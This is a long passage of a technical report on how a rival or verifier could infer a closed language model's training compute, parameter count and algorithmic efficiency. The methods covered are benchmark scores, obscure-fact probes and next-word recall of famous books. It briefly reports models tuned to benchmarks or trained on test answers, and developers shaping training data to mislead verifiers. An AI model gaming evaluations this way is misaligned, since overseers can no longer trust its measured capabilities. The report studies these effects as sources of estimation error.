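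Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear which compute the estimate covers. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining towards a model's training compute and records fine-tuning separately, so a curve fitted to those figures mainly estimates pretraining compute. A verified total might also include all the reinforcement learning that followed.

**Thinking time** can raise a score without any further training. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, each independent of the others, has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied this effect in models from the open Pythia family, using 128 GSM8K problems and up to 10,000 attempts at each. They fitted

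−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^a

and found that all three constants depend on the number of attempts. The exponent a rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.3 with 10,000. A curve calibrated on single attempts is therefore the wrong curve for a score that allows several.

Longer reasoning before a single answer creates a similar problem. Epoch AI did not apply its curves to OpenAI's o1 and o3 or to Gemini 2.5 Pro because these models use extra computation when answering. It still judged that all three had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on their developers' resources and the models they were likely built on. When Epoch AI calculates its index, it uses each model's highest score across thinking settings. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the score then reflects both what the model learned in training and how long it reasoned before answering.

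**Distillation** can lower a small model's loss and raise its benchmark scores. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash's training implicitly includes Pro's compute. The August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B.

**Contamination**, meaning that test questions or close copies of them have leaked into the training data, can produce absurd estimates. Zhang and colleagues mention a modified version of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version of that model scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but the model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests that it was tuned for benchmarks. The BBH boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 70%, so a rival would conclude that the model was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 6ND rule, a model with a billion parameters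 would need more than 160 trillion training tokens to use that much compute.

Such extreme cases are easy to spot, and leading models may be less affected. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, became public had suspiciously high scores on them. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on an older set of mathematics problems and looked for an upward shift in the later models. Among 90 models, the shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect is still possible.

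The best models are also hard to estimate because they score higher than any model with published compute. Extending the old GPQA trend from Llama 3.1 405B's 51% to a score of 90% gives almost 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 70 times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. The extrapolation is too high because it treats gains from better methods, reinforcement learning and thinking time as if they came from more training compute. Recent open models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro are better for calibration, but V4-Pro's pretraining took only about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's reported compute. Even within the Pythia family, Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably predict the largest model's results only from models within a factor of about 100 of its compute.

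Benchmark scores can also lead to underestimates of training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An estimate of Grok 4's compute based on comparing its scores with theirs would have been too low.

### Scores that still track pretraining

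Scores on some benchmarks still clearly track pretraining compute, and most of these benchmarks depend heavily on knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the boundary for post-trained models, which suggests that post-training adds little. Larger models also keep their advantage on this benchmark. In data on frontier models, including many whose weights are secret, Zhang and colleagues found that scores still rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME.

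Similarly, by the third period of an older version of the same leaderboard, MMLU was the only one of six benchmarks on which more compute still clearly improved scores. A rival estimating compute should therefore give MMLU-Pro more weight than a mathematics or instruction-following score. Tests of obscure facts extend the same idea.

Averages over many subjects are also safer than scores in one field, where a developer may have concentrated its post-training. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A rival inferring compute from these scores would rank the two models differently depending on which one it used. When Zhang and colleagues broke their six benchmarks down into independent components, as Ruan and colleagues had done, only the largest component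 rose clearly with compute.

Testing the base model would remove the effects of reinforcement learning and most post-training. This helps most when other base models from the same developer are available for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that, across developers, base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, and that the score boundary for finished models rose more consistently with compute.

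## Estimating parameter count from factual knowledge and memorized text

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem it has never seen, but to give the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was established (1810), it must have stored that year during training. Each parameter can store only a limited amount of information, so better methods raise a small model's score on obscure facts less than its score on reasoning. Scores on obscure facts are therefore a better guide to a model's size.

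### How much a parameter can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount memorized is the information in the dataset minus the information still needed to reconstruct it using the model. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

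Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used artificial facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found a limit of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a limit of about 0.8 bits per parameter in small Transformers that memorized random labels.

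Counting the facts a model knows on a test is not enough to calculate its size from these constants. A founding year with about 500 plausible values takes 9 bits, so a test of 1,400 such facts contains about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Passing the test is evidence of size only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model has learned and the developer didn't train it specifically on those answers.

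Which facts a model picks up depends on how often they appear in its training data as well as on its size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and correct. They fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a sigmoid from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across 16 dense models, and 74–94% within single model families. Their explanation is that a network stores many facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with one another. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference.

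In the middle of the curve for the Llama family, a tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 22 points, while a tenfold increase in published works raised it by about 8. Size has the larger effect, but a rival who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from size and how much from the developer's choice of data.

### Why reasoning scores go out of date

For most other skills, the number of parameters needed has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

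density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. They trained small reference models, fitted their loss on benchmark answers as a function of size, and used larger public models to link that loss to scores. Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. This is the "Densing Law".

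If the trend held, a rival using a year-old calibration would overestimate the size of one of the densest new models by a factor of about 12. Better methods explain only part of the trend. The effective size assumes a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can also raise density by training a small model on much more text.

### Li's knowledge probes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to measure only the part of a model's ability that takes as many parameters in newer models as in older ones. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Examples are the capital of Norway (tier 1), the year of the Battle of Hastings (tier 3), and the country where Tadekho Hill stands, which is Canada (tier 7). Most of the harder questions come from the public database Wikidata or are about the work of particular computer scientists.

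Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six got wrong. As models grow, they master one tier after another, and their average score over the tiers rises almost linearly with the logarithm of size. A test with only one level of difficulty would stop being useful once models had mastered it.

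In the current version, from July 2026, a model's score A is its average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N in billions).

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. To estimate the size of a closed model, a rival solves for N:

N ≈ 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159) billion.

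OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives 10^3.67 billion, or about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Size explains 91% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median fold error was 1.48x. The estimate was within 2x of the true size for 72% of models and within 3x for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

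Little of this error comes from the limited number of questions. For GPT-5.5, the sampling error is less than 1 percentage point, or a little over 10% in estimated size, whereas the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond left a factor-of-two uncertainty in compute. The rest of the error comes from differences between models of the same size, which more questions wouldn't remove.

Time seems to matter much less here than it does for reasoning. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The Densing Law would imply 1.3 points. Even the top of the interval would make an estimate based on two-year-old models only about 3.4x too high. Li also compared the probes with published scores on standard benchmarks:

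| Test | Open models compared | R² with log of size | Monthly change at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

SimpleQA shows the same pattern as the probes, but ten models are too few to support a firm conclusion. GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 24 points a year at a fixed model size.

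For mixture-of-experts models, the score correlates better with the total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) than with the number active on each token (R² = 0.41), which would make sense if the model stores facts across all its experts. The practical advantage may be smaller than those figures imply, because in the first version of the paper the median fold error was 1.49x with total parameters and 1.69x with active ones.

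### When a model knows more than its answers show

The formula's estimates can be far off, as they are for DeepSeek's V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the formula gives 2.2 trillion with thinking mode on and 181 billion with it off. V4-Flash has only 284 billion parameters, but the formula gives 1.5 trillion with thinking off, about eight times its estimate for Pro in the same mode. Thinking usually has a smaller effect. Across 30 pairs, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, though the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.

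Refusals also lower the estimates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of fifth-tier questions, against 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. The probes count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so they can't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that lacks the knowledge. The estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

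The published error rates somewhat understate the method's error because Li's calibration excluded models that refused unusually often or had lost knowledge in post-training. A rival can't know whether a closed model would have been excluded for the same reasons. The method estimates that Hermes 3, another company's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, has only 22 billion parameters.

The paper also shows signs of haste. It discloses that a coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing under the author's spoken direction. Its text estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron-70B has about 490 billion parameters, but its results table gives 86 billion.

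### A scoring rule worth trillions of parameters

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5's size at 9.7 trillion parameters with thinking and 8.8 trillion without. Two outside researchers reran the code and got about 1.5 trillion, with most of the difference coming from one scoring rule.

In that version, a wrong answer subtracted as many points as a right answer added, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on the harder tiers. According to the paper, negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. The line relating score to size became flatter as a result, so the same lead in score implied a larger lead in size.

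In Li's later figures, which use this penalty, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points if negative scores are set to zero and 29.5 points if they aren't. A closed model that scores 10 points above an open one would then be 4.0 times as large under the first rule but only 2.2 times as large under the second.

The reviewers also flagged 131 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. For example, several researchers might share a name, or a place name might refer to more than one place. These questions affected the estimates less. When Li later removed 89 defective questions under the new scoring, the estimates for frontier models changed by less than 5%.

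The 1.5 trillion estimate was also unreliable. Its 90% interval ran from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and the reviewers warned against treating it as the model's true size. Their scoring matched the paper's description but fitted the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. A good fit among open models can't settle which scoring rule gives the better estimate, because the largest open model has 1.6 trillion parameters and the rules disagree most about models above that size.

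The author replied with estimates under different choices about how heavily to penalize wrong answers, whether to replace negative scores with zero, and whether to calibrate on all open models or only on mixture-of-experts ones. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that he should have published a range, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

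The July version drops the penalty, so no score can be negative, and gives 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Dropping the penalty removes the ambiguity in the scoring but doesn't show that a score without penalties is the right one to extrapolate. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which usually guesses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

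The reviewers' tests supported the finding that factual recall at a fixed model size has barely improved over time. The monthly trend stayed close to zero when they changed the scoring, removed the models used to set the tiers and allowed for differences between developers. Knowledge was still related to size among open models, though less tightly. Only the trillion-parameter estimates for individual closed models did not hold.

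### Predicting the next word of famous books

Nikolić tested how well models had memorized famous texts, a method that avoids questions, graders and penalties. Nearly every developer trains on *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, and larger models reproduce them more accurately. For each of 37 such texts, he gave the model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word. He used six fragment lengths, 100 positions per length and five wordings of the request, and counted a position as correct if any of the five answers was right. He did the same with four obscure recent works to measure how well each model predicts text it hasn't memorized.

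Each model then has 444 numbers: its accuracy for every text and length, with and without the accuracy on obscure works subtracted. Nikolić reduced these to a single index, z, as Ruan and colleagues did with benchmark scores (by principal component analysis). Among 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size followed

N ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62z) billion.

The fit had an R² of 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the model's actual size. This was true even for two Hermes models based on Llama 3.1 405B, whose sizes Li's probes underestimate by factors of 7 and 18. The difference may be because models retain much-repeated sentences better than obscure facts after fine-tuning, or because they refuse less often when asked for one word.

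A second method estimates only which of two models is larger. For each text, it averages the models' difference in accuracy over all fragment lengths. If neither model had a real advantage, each of the 37 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore flips their signs in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the observed one. Treating each text as a single unit prevents one unusually well-memorized book from counting six times. Across all pairs of dense models, when the test identified one model as larger, it was correct about 90% of the time.

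Both methods assume that developers expose their models to these texts about equally. Nikolić supports this assumption by finding that the same texts tend to be easiest for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. But this check would miss a developer that repeated all the classics more often than its competitors did, because its model could be more accurate on every text without any change in their order.

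For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić offers only lower bounds. Each bound is the larger of half the formula's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly beats. He reports that the bounds for 16 open models ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

The 86% case is doubtful. He lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, but it is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion according to Li. If that count is right, the bound of 151 billion is slightly too high.

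The two approaches give widely different estimates for closed models. The table gives results for models run without thinking. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the second column comes from putting its published score into Li's formula.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's estimate before halving | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
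| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 99 billion | 49 billion |

The low bounds for the first three models don't contradict their high estimates. But GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6 in the second column and a seventh of its size in the third. Haiku's estimate from facts is below its bound from books, probably because the model refuses so many factual questions. A rival with both sets of results still couldn't confidently rank the leading developers' models by size.

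The bounds for the largest models may also be far too low. The largest dense model available for comparison has 405 billion parameters, so the pairwise test cannot give a higher bound.

### One verified score or free access

A rival could estimate a model's size from a single knowledge benchmark score published by a verifier, but the accuracy would depend heavily on the benchmark. The scatter in the estimated logarithm of size is proportional to √(1/R² − 1), which is about twice as large for MMLU-Pro as for Li's probes on the 25 models with MMLU-Pro scores. If the probes are accurate to about 3x either way, MMLU-Pro would be accurate to roughly 10x, even before allowing for its upward drift. A rival could therefore get a useful order of magnitude from one score on a graded test of obscure facts, but little more than a rough size class from one MMLU-Pro score.

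A rival with free access to the model can run such tests without the verifier's help. Li's test uses 1,400 questions, and Nikolić's uses 123,000 short prompts. The rival can also see which questions the model refused, rephrase them, and check the result against estimates based on price, speed or token probabilities.

Wrong answers also provide evidence of whether two models share weights. Li found that models built on the same weights often invent the same false answer to an obscure question, whereas models from different developers rarely do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer in 56% of the cases where both were wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so in less than 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model rather than just adjusting it. Many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen questions at most, but they provide information that a single overall score does not.

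A verified score has an advantage over free access because the verifier can rule out web search, fix the amount of thinking, and test the base model before post-training has taught it to refuse. If refusals and post-training cause much of the error in Li's estimates, a verified score for the base model could reveal more about size than thousands of queries to the finished product.

These controls don't help if the developer shapes the training data to mislead. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymized text so that they would rely on supplied documents instead of memory. One such model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text. An ordinary model with 135 million parameters scored 12.5%. Training on the test's answers would instead make a small model look large, so the developer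 would have to commit to its weights before seeing the questions, as in Liang and colleagues' protocol.

A knowledge score can also be used to estimate a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count, since compute and token totals give only its active parameters. For V4-Pro, those totals give 49 billion active parameters, and its score on Li's probes with thinking on implies 2.2 trillion parameters overall. A rival would infer that the model uses about 2% of its parameters on each token, close to the true 3%.

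## Measuring a developer's algorithmic efficiency

A rival who estimates training compute from a loss or a benchmark score can greatly overestimate it if the developer's methods are unusually good. If a verifier also publishes the compute total, the rival can divide the estimate by that total to measure how good the methods are.

### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is

M = C_ref / C_used,

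where C_used is the compute the developer used and C_ref is the compute a reference method would need for the same result. If a result costs the reference method 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer reached it with 2 × 10²⁵, the multiplier is 5. Researchers also call this the compute-equivalent gain. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for example, a gain of 2x means that a technique lets a model reach the same loss with half the compute.

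With a verified loss, the rival can take C_ref from a scaling law. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.880, so a verified loss of 1.880 and a verified total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP give the multiplier of 5. Neither figure is remarkable by itself, since the compute is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and ordinary methods could reach that loss with enough chips. Any error in the loss or the reference law carries over to the multiplier. If this loss is off by up to 0.01, the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.2 to 13.

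The same method works for benchmark scores, with C_ref taken from a curve of scores against compute. For example, an estimate based on GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score put DeepSeek-V2's training compute at nearly 120 times its actual value. That ratio is DeepSeek-V2's multiplier relative to GPT-4. Sampling error on the benchmark's 198 questions makes the multiplier uncertain by a factor of about 2.5.

The multiplier also depends on how the developer divided its compute between model size and data. Under the Chinchilla law, the 20-billion-parameter model trained on 16.2 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 1.974 with 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute-optimal run reaches the same loss with 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model's multiplier is 0.3 even though it uses the same methods as the reference. A rival who also knows the token count can correct for this by calculating the parameter count from compute and tokens,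 then comparing the model with a reference model that has the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

### The data multiplier

A token count and a loss give a similar measure of how well the developer uses its text:

data multiplier = D_ref / D_used,

where D_ref is the number of tokens the reference method would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses this reference law for a standard training method:

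L = 1.89 + 1.30 / D^0.23.

Inverting the law gives the "effective data" of any training run, and the ratio for two runs is

[(L₁ − 1.89) / (L₂ − 1.89)]^(1/0.23).

If a new method lowers the loss from 3.7 to 3.5 on the same text, the ratio is (1.81 / 1.61)^4.35 ≈ 1.66, so the old method would have needed 66% more text to reach 3.5. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports such ratios between two methods, which makes the results less dependent on the choice of reference.

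The megadocs law describes the loss with unlimited compute, when only the amount of text limits it. In an ordinary run, model size also limits the loss. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 280 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.974 with 0.54 trillion tokens, while a compute-optimal run needs 1.34 trillion to reach the same loss. A rival who compared only the token counts would report a data multiplier of 2.5, even though the developer had only trained a larger model. The rival therefore also needs the parameter count N, which they can calculate from the compute total. They can then find D_ref by solving the Chinchilla law for a reference model of the same size.

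Some measured data multipliers are large. With 200 million tokens of text, two methods in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) were 2.29 and 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard method. *q0* (2026) reports multipliers of about 12 to 16 for models trained on 100 million tokens, based on their average accuracy on easy benchmarks. These accuracy-based estimates are imprecise, because the reference model scored 64.3% with both 1.0 and 1.2 billion tokens. The methods in both papers are meant for developers with more compute than text, so a method can have a high data multiplier but a low compute multiplier.

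### One result, two unknowns

A run's effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the term, is its compute times its compute multiplier. A loss determines only effective compute, not its two factors. For example, a loss of 1.880 implies an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, which could mean 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 1 or 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 10.

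Estimating compute from a loss therefore requires assuming the developer's efficiency, and estimating efficiency requires a compute figure from another source. If a rival used the same loss for both, the scaling law would give the same value, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, for the compute used and the reference compute. The multiplier would then always be 1, whatever the developer's actual efficiency.

Without a verified total, compute has to be estimated from evidence such as the number of chips and the length of the run. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, so could the multiplier. A verified total removes this source of error, which may be the larger one for developers that no longer disclose their compute.

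### From a series of models to a rate of progress

Comparing two models from the same developer shows how quickly its algorithms are improving. Suppose the older model has a loss of 1.95 and the newer one, released 18 months later, has a loss of 1.90. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the newer model would have needed 14 times as much compute if the developer's methods had not changed. If the verified totals show that it used only 5 times as much, the multiplier has risen by a factor of 14/5 = 2.8. That is a factor of 2.8^(1/1.5) ≈ 2 per year, so the compute the developer needs for the same result halves each year.

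Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of estimate for the whole field in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They used the Chinchilla formula but let each parameter and each token count for more every year, at constant rates fitted to the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is a reduction of about 2.8x a year.

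The unrounded median estimate was 7.5 months, which over nine years gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed a gain even half that large. Nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute for the comparison.

Their calculation assumes that all developers are equally efficient in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the estimate. A developer usually decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. If developers with better methods can compete with less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to use the worst methods. Extra data will then seem to help less than it really does, so the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimate the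 rate of progress. If developers with better methods use more data instead, the fit will underestimate it.

Whitfill simulated a true growth rate of 45% a year and got estimates of 93% or 16.5%, depending on whether better methods were used with less data or more. Controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill roughly calculates from this gap that the estimated growth rate could be nine times too high. Correcting the whole trend by that factor would reduce it from 2.8x a year to about 1.12x. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data.

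*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running models rather than from training compute. The price of running models that reach a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10x a year. The paper then restricts the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves about 3x a year for better algorithms. This rate describes the cost of using models, which can fall faster or slower than the cost of training them.

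### Stitching benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period than any single benchmark can. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on one scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the sigmoid and a is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1, because the scale would otherwise be arbitrary.

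To measure efficiency, they then added training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation differ in scale but share a recipe. With k known, each model's capability and compute give its b. A rise of Δb is worth a compute multiplier of

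M = e^(Δb/k).

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average k of 0.168 gives 1.77, so algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives about 4x a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20x. The full range of estimates is 1x to 50x. A low k means compute adds little, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. The calculation also assumes that k is the same for every developer and every year, which would hide any method that works better at larger scale.

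A rival with two verified models would face the same difficulty. If the newer model had the same compute as the older one and a capability 0.3 higher, the multiplier would have risen by a factor of 4.5 with the Llama 2 value of k and by a factor of 12 with the Llama 3.1 value. Verified compute and scores for models from the developer's own family would give a better value of k.

### The dispute over catch-up progress

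*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. It measures the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of capability. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, the paper identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes was a 60-fold reduction a year, and the median was 16-fold.

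Each line is based on only a few models, and some of the slopes are implausibly steep. Epoch AI notes that one level gave 30,000x a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, over a year. The gap probably reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

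Critics suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because they used compute wastefully. Removing both models lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The estimate is therefore less fragile than the worst individual slopes suggest, although later models may owe part of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count distilled models, which learn from an existing model's outputs. A developer matching an existing model can use this method, but the first developer to reach that level could not. The *Rosetta Stone* calculation leaves out models known to be distilled, while MIRI's includes them on the grounds that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. MIRI's figure is more relevant to how soon followers will have enough compute to match a capability. The lower estimates are a better guide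 for judging the methods of a developer at the frontier.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. If that is right, a multiplier of 5 would be unremarkable against a reference method from a year earlier but a substantial lead over a rival's current methods.

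### Differences between and within companies

Rates for the whole field say little about whether one developer is ahead of another. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers directly, using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models. With y as the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, they fitted

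ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + company + model.

The period term is the progress that all developers share. The company term is a developer's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. The slope β was 0.789, so dividing any of the other terms by β converts it into powers of ten of compute:

M = 10^(term/β).

For example, the term for the last period, which began in July 2024, was 0.692, so shared progress since the first period, which ended in September 2023, was 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5x.

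Company effects explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. The table converts some of these effects into multipliers relative to small developers. Each range extends one standard error either way and doesn't include uncertainty in β.

| Company | Multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 1.2x to 4.4x |
| Meta | 4.8x | 2.1x to 11x |
| Google | 6.2x | 3.5x to 11x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 1.3x to 60x |
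| OpenAI | 10x | 1.4x to 79x |
| xAI | 13x | 1.5x to 118x |
| Microsoft | about 60x | 47x to 78x |
| Nvidia | about 60x | 50x to 76x |

The ranges are widest for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which publish little about the scale of their models. None of the three differs from small developers by a statistically significant amount. The study therefore shows that company advantages exist, but provides almost no information about their size at these three companies, whose methods rivals would most like to know.

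The highest multipliers are probably due in large part to larger models whose compute isn't included in the data. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text from such models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and retraining it, yet Mertens and colleagues list it at 10^21.4 FLOP. Under the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so the figure can include only the retraining.

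Differences within companies were also large. After allowing for company and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from specialisation, since a model built for programming may do poorly on a test of general knowledge. On MATH Level 5, the gap was 186x. A rival who knew one model's multiplier would have only a rough idea of the next one's, unless the two models had the same purpose and similar training.

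Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to scale. That finding relies on outside estimates of compute. For GPT-4.5, the best model in their data, they use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and four times the figure reported for the later GPT-6 Astra.

The compute estimate affects how much of a change the formula attributes to scale and how much to the model's own efficiency. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, it attributes a gain of 2.9 to scale and a loss of 1.3 to GPT-4.5 being inefficient for an OpenAI model. (Both figures are in the units of the formula's left-hand side.) If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth as much compute, and β stayed the same, the gain from scale would be 2.1 and the loss only 0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from outside estimates, and scale still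 explained most of the progress among the best models. But that version omits large secret models, so it can't show how efficient they are.

### Dependence on the reference and on scale

A single multiplier implies that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. This is true only if the reducible loss falls with the same exponent under both methods. If it falls as C^−γ for the reference and C^−γ′ for the new method, setting the two losses equal gives

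M ∝ C^(γ′/γ − 1).

When γ′ is larger than γ, the multiplier grows with compute even if the developer changes nothing else.

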